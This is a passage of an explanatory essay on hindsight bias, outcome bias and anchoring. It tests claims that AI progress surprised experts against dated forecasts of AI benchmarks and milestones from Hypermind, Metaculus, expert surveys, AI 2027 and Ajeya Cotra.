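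Dorst accepts that the shift is not rational for someone certain of her earlier probability, as with a fair coin. He also accepts that people may trust their earlier opinions too much and so shift too far. The dispute is therefore partly about which question people are answering, and experiments don't always make that clear.

### Which experiments still show an error

In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), the philosopher Mikkel Gerken replies that psychologists did not need Hedden's warning. He restates Hedden's argument as two principles and says that psychologists often recognise them, use them in their explanations, and design and interpret studies with them in mind. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

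Baron and Hershey's work on outcome bias supports Hedden. In 1988, as Sanchirico notes, they wrote that someone who doesn't know a decision-maker's probabilities may assume a higher one for an outcome that occurred. This is much of Hedden's first argument, made three decades before him. Baron and Hershey tried to block the inference by giving people the odds, but Sanchirico was not sure they had fully succeeded. In their medical cases, people could still imagine that the doctor knew something about the particular patient that the description left out.

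Scholars who applied the research to law were less careful. Sanchirico searched their large literature and found only two references to the rational use of outcomes, both in footnotes. One experiment they relied on, by Kamin and Rachlinski, concerned a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge in winter. Fewer than a quarter of the people who judged the risk beforehand thought a flood was more than 10% likely, compared with well over half of those who judged it after a flood. But the city had built the bridge and run it for months, so those judging afterwards could reasonably suspect that it knew more than they did.

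Fischhoff's second experiment, which used the hypothetical design, avoids that problem because all the students had read the same short passages and nobody had hidden evidence. The other problem remains, because a student could still be unsure what she would have said if she hadn't been told the ending. The average rise of 9.2 points, from 25%, is almost the same as the shift in the worked example. A student who thought she was equally likely to have said 10% or 40% could have made that shift rationally, provided she believed that endings she rated as more likely did happen more often.

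That is a lot of trust to place in guesses about an obscure colonial war, and someone who trusted them less would rationally shift less. So some of the 9.2 points were probably an error, but we can't tell how many from the average alone. A rational person who believes a false report will draw false conclusions from it, so the fact that most of the endings were false doesn't settle whether the shift was irrational.

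The memory design provides stronger evidence because researchers have each person's original forecast. A forecaster who forgets her numbers and reconstructs them by Bayes' rule will still get many of them wrong. But if she has an accurate idea of how good her forecasts are, her errors should roughly cancel out, because she will remember her low forecasts as higher than they were and her high ones as lower. In the Nixon study, the errors did not cancel out for events that students believed had happened. On the fitted line, every forecast below about 86% was remembered as higher than it was. Even if it was reasonable for these students to use the outcome, they gave it too much weight. They may have thought they were better forecasters than they were.

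In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń used ten experiments with 2,043 people to try to demonstrate the bias instead of assuming it. In the first, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides there will be no flood this year and spends the flood protection money on their kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others that a sudden flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the flood thought a flood had been more likely and that the farmer had had less reason to expect a dry year.

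When the same participants judged both endings, the difference was much smaller. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as a sign of bias, since people who can compare the cases seem to agree that the outcome should make little difference. But someone following Bayes' rule would also give two identical cases the same probability once she had seen both. In the worked example, she would put both at 32% after seeing one case with the event and one without it. Better evidence of bias is that the story describes the flood as following a downpour "that nobody saw coming", which should have discouraged readers from concluding that the farmer had good reason to expect the flood.

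The best test would let researchers calculate the rational shift, and Sanchirico sketched one. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with 75 red balls and 25 black and the other with the reverse. One group sees a ball drawn from the chosen urn, and the experimenter puts it back. If the ball was red, this group should think there is a 75% chance that the urn is mostly red, and if it was black, 25%. A second group hasn't seen the ball, so its best estimate of the first group's probability is 50%. Then both groups see a red ball drawn from the same urn. The second group should now think it more likely that the first group also saw red the first time, so its estimate of the first group's probability before the second draw should rise to 56%, and any rise beyond that is hindsight bias.

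### What a written forecast settles

As long as the forecaster in the invented case can't see her dated file, she can reasonably use the outcome to help reconstruct the probability she gave. Once she opens the file and finds 20%, she has nothing left to estimate, and it would be a mistake to keep believing the 60% she remembered.

The file doesn't show whether 20% was the right number. The reviewer in the worked example would have judged this forecast 5 points too low before the result, when her average was 25%, and 14 points too low afterwards, when her average was 34%. This is a fair criticism of the forecaster, and Hedden's argument supports it. But it doesn't apply to the laboratory's decision to wait, because 34% is still below the break-even point of 40%.

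If the forecaster also recorded her evidence and reasoning, the reviewer has less to guess about but may still be unsure how much weight each piece of evidence deserved.

Writing down a prediction also doesn't necessarily stop a result from feeling expected. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 scientists who presented posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their research, recording their questions and planned analyses before seeing the results. Preregistration had almost no relation to how expected they said the results seemed afterwards (r = −0.01). The study relied on self-reports, did not randomly assign scientists to preregister, and doesn't show what happens when people reread a number they wrote down. But it is a reason not to assume that recording a prediction will correct anyone's impressions.

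A reviewer can learn much more from a series of forecasts than from one. Suppose she is unsure whether the evidence supported a probability of 10% or 40% for each of five events, and three of them happen. If the events are independent and the same figure is right for all five, the chance that it is 40% rises from 50% to 97%, and her average estimate rises from 25% to 39%. Hedden thinks that people who disagree about what evidence supports should be guided by track records in this way. The reviewer also has to count the two events that did not happen. If she counted only the three that did, she would put the chance that 40% is right at 98%, and she would raise it with every further success she picked out, whichever figure was right.

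## What dated AI forecasts show against later accounts

A series of dated, written forecasts can also test claims about a whole field. People looking back on AI often say that its progress was obvious in advance, that nobody saw it coming, or that experts always underestimate it. Few writers make these claims so strongly in print, but some make milder versions, which the forecasts can also test.

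In June 2022 an AI system scored 50.3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Professional forecasters had expected 12.7% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). A reader of the report, who admitted to judging after the event, commented that "even (say) a score of 80% should have had more than 5% chance".

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that AI's progress had "completely caught me off guard, not only myself but many, many people", which is close to saying that nobody saw it coming. Grey and Segerie (2025) quote him in *The AI Risk Spectrum* to support their broader claim that "AI capabilities have consistently surprised experts for over a decade."

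### Mathematics in 2022

Steinhardt opened a forecasting contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. At the time, the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

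The forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far outside the ranges the forecasters had thought likely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a benchmark that tests whether systems can recognise images altered to fool them.

The score of 50.3% on MATH was not obvious in advance to people with money and reputations at stake. The Hypermind forecasters may have had trouble expressing their views, because the website limited how wide a range they could give. But Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought that even without the limit he would very likely have given less than a 5% chance to a score of 50.3% or higher. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group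 gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%, even with four more years of progress. When Steinhardt's research group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do.

The Hypermind forecasters correctly expected a score above 50%, but their date of June 2025 was wrong by three years. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he found their forecast surprisingly high.

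The reader who thought an 80% score deserved a higher probability gave two reasons. By mid-2021 researchers had tried only a few systems on MATH, so forecasters had little basis for a narrow range. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Anyone could have known both facts in 2021, so the comment doesn't commit the historian's fallacy. But LAMBADA is the kind of example that comes to mind once MATH scores have jumped, so hindsight may have influenced the choice. The reader also proposed a better test, which was to plot how scores rose on many benchmarks after their release.

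The size of the miss was partly due to luck. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and the previous best score was about 7%. If the researchers had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might have cited the contest as proof that forecasters overestimate AI, even though the technology would have been the same.

### A year that was less of a surprise

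In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, and he scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th percentile. His forecast was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better.

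Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. Before the result was known, when their median forecast was 72.5%, Steinhardt wrote that this seemed too low because combining two existing methods would already give about 74.2%. Hindsight therefore cannot explain his criticism.

Grey and Segerie count 2023 as another year in which forecasters underestimated progress, citing Steinhardt's two percentiles. But a result at the 41st percentile means the forecast was slightly too high, and a result at the 66th is unremarkable. They also write that experts did even worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt had that impression in 2022, based on informal hallway conversations, but in 2023 he reported that the experts did better than the generalists. Grey and Segerie may have misread him, but by presenting a mixed year as another surprise, they make the pattern look stronger than it was.

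Steinhardt had published his reasoning as well as his numbers, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The MATH record also depended on the release of GPT-4 and on someone then training it further on mathematics. Steinhardt did not think it was obvious that both would happen, "even with the benefit of hindsight".

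The Forecasting Research Institute collected long-range forecasts from 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, pandemics, climate change or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In its 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, including on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so their low forecasts for AI did not come from general caution about technology.

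Judging these forecasts depends a good deal on what each forecaster knew and when. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave less than a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. The 50.3% result had come out around the time many of them were answering, and Steinhardt points out that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it. One participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did. He had different evidence in 2022 from almost everyone else, so the claim that "nobody saw it coming" was false of anyone in his position.

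### Ten milestones out of thirty-two

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, asking among other things when 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a hit song, would become feasible. For each task, researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. If experts always underestimate AI, these timelines should have been too long.

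Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the forecasts six and a half years later. "Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to, so he scored the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that 10 were.

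The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Levermore recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times longer, and again as if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. Both changes made the score worse, one to 0.26 and the other to 0.27, though his summary and his detailed list disagree about which is which. If the researchers had consistently predicted dates that were far too late, the earlier dates should have improved their score.

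How good is 0.19? When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. But suppose someone had known only that the researchers expected about 9 tasks out of 32, and had given each task a 28% chance. With 10 tasks judged feasible, that person would have scored

$$(0.28-0.31)^2 + 0.31 \times 0.69 \approx 0.22$$

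By this comparison, the researchers' knowledge of the individual tasks improved their score by about 0.03. The improvement was probably slightly larger, because Levermore rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the researchers had stated, and he thinks his shortcuts raised the score by 5% to 10%.

The larger uncertainty is in the count of 10. Levermore was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. The researchers had been somewhat too optimistic if it was 7, and had badly underestimated AI if it was 15. Graders who interpret "feasible" differently could therefore reach either conclusion from the same survey.

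The near-perfect total also hides errors in both directions. AI had moved faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and playing games. In early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, people were talking about writing and coding. Anyone who judged the researchers on those tasks alone would have concluded that experts underestimate AI.

### Which kind of progress counts

Metaculus forecasters show a similar split. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI from the site, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) checked where each result fell within the crowd's forecast. If forecasts lean neither high nor low and their ranges are the right width, a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the forecast range. Across all the questions, the results were consistent with this.

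The crowd's forecasts showed no overall bias because errors on different subjects cancelled out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could have been chance. Despite the lack of overall bias, the forecasts were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over every possible answer, and worse than the site's average on other subjects.

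Whether the crowd underestimated AI therefore depends on which questions a reader thinks are about AI. There are good reasons to drop some of them. For example, several questions about computing power used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Without those questions, the crowd appears to have underestimated AI. But someone who drops them after seeing the answers is also choosing the conclusion, because they already know how dropping them will change it.

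An earlier analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions on AI, from July 2021, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Its readers could reasonably have worried about hype at the time, but within a year, results on the MATH benchmark gave them reason to worry that forecasters were underestimating progress.

### The forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would develop in 2025, and 421 did. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

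| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 matches a human expert baseline | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
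| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | About half the result |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | About three times the result |

These forecasters were not typical. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They overestimated public concern and scores on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated revenue by nearly half, though an outdated starting figure in the survey accounts for part of that error. The low revenue forecast doesn't fit the view that they were simply enthusiasts, who would be expected to forecast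 too high on everything.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Those who expected it later forecast very slightly more accurately overall, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so neither group had much reason to claim from the year's results that it had been right all along.

The survey is also a weaker test than one using five unrelated benchmarks would be. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath tend to rise with scores on the other three, perhaps because a generally better model does better on all of them. A single strong model late in the year could have made all five forecasts look low.

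Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. When she reviewed her answers in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was little more than half the actual figure. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical usefulness. She felt she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but she had not recorded clear predictions then, "so it's hard to say".

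That hesitation is right, because without the old numbers nobody can tell whether her impression has shifted to fit what happened later.

### Forecasts made since then

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows AI from 2025 to superintelligence. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised. At that pace, a development expected after two years would take about three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from about 2027 to about 2030. He and his co-authors overestimated AI progress over the period they graded, which contradicts the popular claim that experts always underestimate it.

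A single figure for pace also depends on what the graders measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, combines three approaches, based on how much AI speeds up coding, revenue, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It gives the most weight to the coding speed-up and explains why, while acknowledging that task length is easier to measure. If the three measures disagree, someone grading the scenario later could make it look fast or slow by choosing among them.

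Two other sets of forecasts concern measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software tasks that a system can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives forecasts for the 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The groups disagreed much more about when the record would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

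On 8 May, when the survey was nearly over, METR added an early version of a stronger model, Anthropic's Mythos. People who answered in April therefore had different evidence from those who answered the same question after 8 May. Anyone who grades the panel at the end of the year will need the date of each answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its panel's median forecasts for a hard coding benchmark as low, and recalls that participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI. That is a sensible reason to suspect the new forecasts, but those for 2030 have not yet been proved wrong. Some forecasters also expected fast progress despite the low median, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

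Cotra also judged one of her own forecasts before its deadline. In January 2026 she predicted that METR's record time horizon at a 50% success rate would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in March she called her forecast much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough to test such a model. But reaching about 12 hours by February still made the forecast of 24 hours by December look too low, and she was right to revise it.

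The word "again" in her title is harder to justify, because two months earlier she had reported that her 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. Readers who see only the later title would think she had made the same error twice. She may never get a final score for the 24-hour forecast, since she doubts that METR can build tasks hard enough to measure the best systems at the end of the year.

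### How hindsight gets into the grading

A dated forecast fixes the number in advance, but hindsight can still affect how people interpret it. Someone has to decide later whether the predicted event happened, and by then that person knows what AI can do.

In August 2026, Cotra scored ten of her January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and found some hard to grade. She had named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, at about 80% each, and five harder ones at about 20%. The forecast about solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad was easy to grade, because several systems got perfect marks. It was harder to tell whether AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring. Fable's assessment was that this had probably happened without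 anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably had not happened. Cotra marked the forecast as unclear.

One of Cotra's 20% forecasts was that AI would write from scratch a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that they could explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra thought the forecast had been "beaten in spirit", because in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Her Brier score for this forecast is 0.64 if the event counts as having happened and 0.04 if it doesn't.

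Her reading makes her forecast look worse, so vanity doesn't explain it. But it relies on her memory of what she meant seven months earlier, which she recalled after the mathematical results had impressed her. She may well remember correctly, but people's memories of their own numbers shift towards the outcome, and there is no obvious reason why their memories of their own definitions would be more reliable.

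Even the wording of a criterion can change. In the January post, as copied to a discussion forum, the criterion for another 20% forecast is a win rate in the game *Slay the Spire 2* "comparable to a top player". In the August post, the comparison is with a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, which is probably an easier standard. Cotra doesn't explain the difference, and she may have clarified the original soon after publishing it. AI had not yet met either version of the criterion, so the change didn't affect the result.

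A rule can also exist but be hard to find. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. A reader asked Steinhardt whether such scores should count, since nothing in the text of the Metaculus question excluded them. Someone else replied that the questions had always assumed no calculator, and pointed to a comment from early 2022 stating this. The comment shows what the question's designers intended, but forecasters who had read only the question may have assumed something else.

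Sometimes the subject of a forecast ceases to exist. Respondents to the 2025 survey estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk rating for its models in four areas. Their median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 40% for persuasion, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised three of the ratings. It removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and the organisers voided that question.

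| Treatment of the persuasion question | Brier score of the median forecasts |
|---|---|
| Leave it out, as the organisers did | 0.26 |
| Count it as "not raised" | 0.23 |
| Count it as "raised" | 0.28 |

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The forecasters did slightly worse than that if the question about the rating OpenAI abolished is voided, and slightly better if the rating counts as not raised. Voiding the question seems fairer, but the survey would have been easier to grade if its resolution criteria had covered abolished ratings.

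Benchmarks can also change after a forecast, and their reported results can be revised or incomplete. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later updated it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks and comes from one model, though others might have scored higher. The Cybench result is 32 out of 39 (82%) because Anthropic reproduced only 39 of the 40 tasks. The missing task hardly matters, since it could have moved the score only to 80% or 82.5%. FrontierMath gained a harder set of problems in the summer of 2025, after people had made their forecasts, so a careless grader could have compared those forecasts with scores on the wrong set.

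One forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel will be tested entirely by later judgement. The panel considered three descriptions of AI in 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) points out that the question asked what share of panellists will choose each description at the end of 2030. The Institute then presented the average expert's answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But panellists will have had years by then to get used to whatever happens. If a development feels inevitable, they might call it moderate, although the same people would have called it rapid in 2025. The question would then partly measure how progress looks in hindsight.

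### Which forecasts people go back to

Grading only some forecasts can mislead people even if each grade is fair. The annual *State of AI Report* avoids this by grading all of its predictions in the next edition, and it leaves their original wording unchanged. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

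The authors acknowledge that partial hits leave room for generous grading. They graded their ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate for that year is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if they count as half. They also gave no probabilities. A rate of 48% would be impressive for events that had a 20% chance and poor for events that had an 80% chance. The authors say that most of their predictions were of unlikely events. They may be right, but readers could have checked this only if each prediction had included a probability.

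One of their misses shows why a deadline matters. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It had not happened a year later, so they recorded a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A writer could now present the prediction as remarkable foresight or as a failure, depending on their sympathies, but the full record shows that it was right about the direction and early by several years.

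Most forecasters don't publish a complete record, and readers hear about the ones who turned out to be interesting. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo and an interviewer go through one of his earlier forecasts, including the parts that didn't happen. That is a fair way to treat one forecast, but the title introduces him as the writer of *AI 2027*, and magazines have less reason to revisit forecasts by people who never became well known. If 100 people each write a detailed forecast that has a 5% chance of looking prophetic by luck, about five will look prophetic, and readers will hear about those five. Finding out whether such forecasts deserve trust would require collecting all 100.

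Selection can also happen earlier, when forecasters choose which questions to answer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take the new AI Digest survey and told them that every question was optional. This probably brings in more people, but those who skip the questions they find hardest may end up with better records than those who answer everything.

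### A wrong forecast is not a false memory

Hindsight bias concerns what forecasters remember predicting, so none of these errors is hindsight bias by itself. A forecaster who predicted 12.7% for MATH, saw a result of 50.3% and remembers predicting 12.7% was badly wrong but has no hindsight bias. A forecaster who was almost exactly right in predicting 40% for FrontierMath would still show the bias if she had predicted 62% for Cybench and now remembers predicting 75%. Accuracy reports compare forecasts with outcomes and don't record what the forecasters remember.

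The 2025 survey would suit an experiment of this kind because the organisers have dated answers from 421 people. They could ask each person to recall those answers, as Fischhoff and Beyth did with the Nixon forecasts. If people remembered their Cybench forecasts as higher than they were, closer to 82%, and their SWE-bench Verified forecasts as lower, closer to 80.9%, ordinary forgetting could not explain both shifts. The organisers would need people who had not looked at their answers since the survey. Finding them would get harder every month, because the results are public and keen forecasters tend to check their scores.

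Accurate short-term forecasts are also weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about the questions people argue over most. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can have a track record on the arrival of AGI, because it has not arrived, and that someone well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be poorly calibrated on a vaguer event decades away. They add that forecasts can change what they predict. A prediction of fast progress attracts money and talent, which may speed progress up. If so, the forecast may have helped to make itself true, and its accuracy would overstate how much the forecaster knew.

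## Anchoring in experiments

Anchoring can distort a forecast as the forecaster makes it, even if the forecast is honestly recorded and fairly graded. Psychologists study anchoring by giving similar groups of people different starting numbers and comparing their answers.

### A wheel and a multiplication

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes one of the two best-known demonstrations of anchoring. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among people who got 10 and 45% among people who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

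In the other, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Hardly anyone can finish the calculation in five seconds, so people multiply the first few numbers and guess the rest. The median answer was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

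The wheel experiment is more famous, but the multiplication experiment is closer to the invented forecaster's case, because in both the starting point was part of the evidence. Both groups of students had the same information, so the gap between their estimates can't be due to anything they learned from the anchor.

Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why people misjudge the odds in a series of events. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time (0.9⁷) and the second wins 50%. People also preferred the 50% bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people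 start from the chance of success on a single draw and don't adjust far enough from it. The same habit would make people too confident in a plan with many steps and not worried enough about a machine with many parts that could fail. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) caution that such cases may resemble the wheel-of-fortune experiment only superficially.

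### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index expresses the effect as a share of the distance between the two anchors:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{median after high anchor} - \text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

Suppose researchers ask one group whether a technology will arrive before or after 2030, ask another group the same about 2070, and then ask everyone for their best guess. If the median guesses are 2040 and 2056, they differ by 16 years while the anchors differ by 40, so the index is 16/40, or 0.4. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the median guesses were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

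The index doesn't show which group the anchor affected more, so Jacowitz and Kahneman added a group that saw no anchors (*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, 1995). That group's median estimate for the length of the Mississippi was 800 miles. The median was 300 miles among people who first considered 70 miles and 1,500 among people who first considered 2,000, which gives an index of 0.62. The river is about 2,350 miles long, so the high anchor happened to make people's answers much more accurate. An anchor's effect on accuracy doesn't show whether people were right to follow it.

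### Four explanations

| Explanation | What the anchor does | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | People start at the anchor and stop at the first value that seems plausible | Less time to think means more anchoring |
| Selective retrieval | Considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it | The anchor has little effect on questions to which those facts don't apply |
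| Scale distortion | The anchor changes how large other numbers seem, without changing what people believe about the object | The effect disappears when people answer in different units |
| Rational use of limited time | People adjust until another step would cost more than it is worth | Costlier time means more anchoring |

Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed the last explanation in 2018. As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose someone's starting point is 40 years from the truth and each step of thinking halves the remaining error. She considers a step worth the effort only if it removes at least four years of error. The first three steps remove 20, 10 and 5 years, but a fourth would remove only 2.5, so she stops 5 years short. If she is in a hurry and a step has to remove at least eight years, she stops after two steps, 10 years short. Her answer is biased towards the anchor in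 both cases, but correcting it further would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth to her.

Strack and Mussweiler tested selective retrieval on 32 students, telling them that the anchors were random. Some first judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. They then estimated either its height or its width. Other students answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. Estimates were 1.75 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one when both questions concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 higher when the dimension changed.

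This is what selective retrieval predicts, since facts that make a gate seem tall are mostly irrelevant to its width. It also counts against scale distortion, because an anchor that distorted people's sense of metres should have affected estimates of both height and width. But each condition had only about eight students, and later tests of selective retrieval have mostly failed to support it. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, could not reproduce one of the theory's main findings. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Štěpán Bahník asked people to name an example of the kind of thing they had just compared with an anchor, and found that the anchor did not make them more likely to name examples associated with its value. An earlier study did support selective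 retrieval. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that a comparison should add nothing if making the estimate would bring the same facts to mind anyway, and their results supported this.

Frederick and Mochon (2012) found no anchoring when the anchor and the answer were in different units, which gives some support to scale distortion.

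Two explanations of anchoring, insufficient adjustment and rational use of time, both predict that people anchor more when they are in a hurry. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing figures that were half or double the truth. The median time taken was 124 seconds with a time limit and 266 without. High-anchor estimates exceeded low-anchor estimates by 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference small enough to be chance. In another experiment, 368 people answered questions such as the height of the tallest redwood, taking about 4 seconds with a limit and 10 without. The anchors had a large effect, but hurrying did not increase it. Across all four experiments, the correlation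 between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.09.

The remaining two experiments changed how people answered, and ordinary anchoring disappeared in both. When people clicked on a line to estimate the distance between two cities, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. When they chose between two possible answers, the anchor had no clear effect, though only 60 of a planned 100 people took part. Much of the evidence for anchoring may therefore depend on people writing down their own number.

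Röseler and colleagues conclude that the theory of insufficient adjustment is wrong in its current form, but they think a version in which people adjust back and forth is the most promising theory. Their results are weaker evidence against the rational explanation, because they did not pay participants for accuracy and people under a time limit may have thought faster instead of stopping earlier. Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on a starting number when they were penalized for taking longer, though Röseler and colleagues doubt that the unusual task in that study measured ordinary anchoring.

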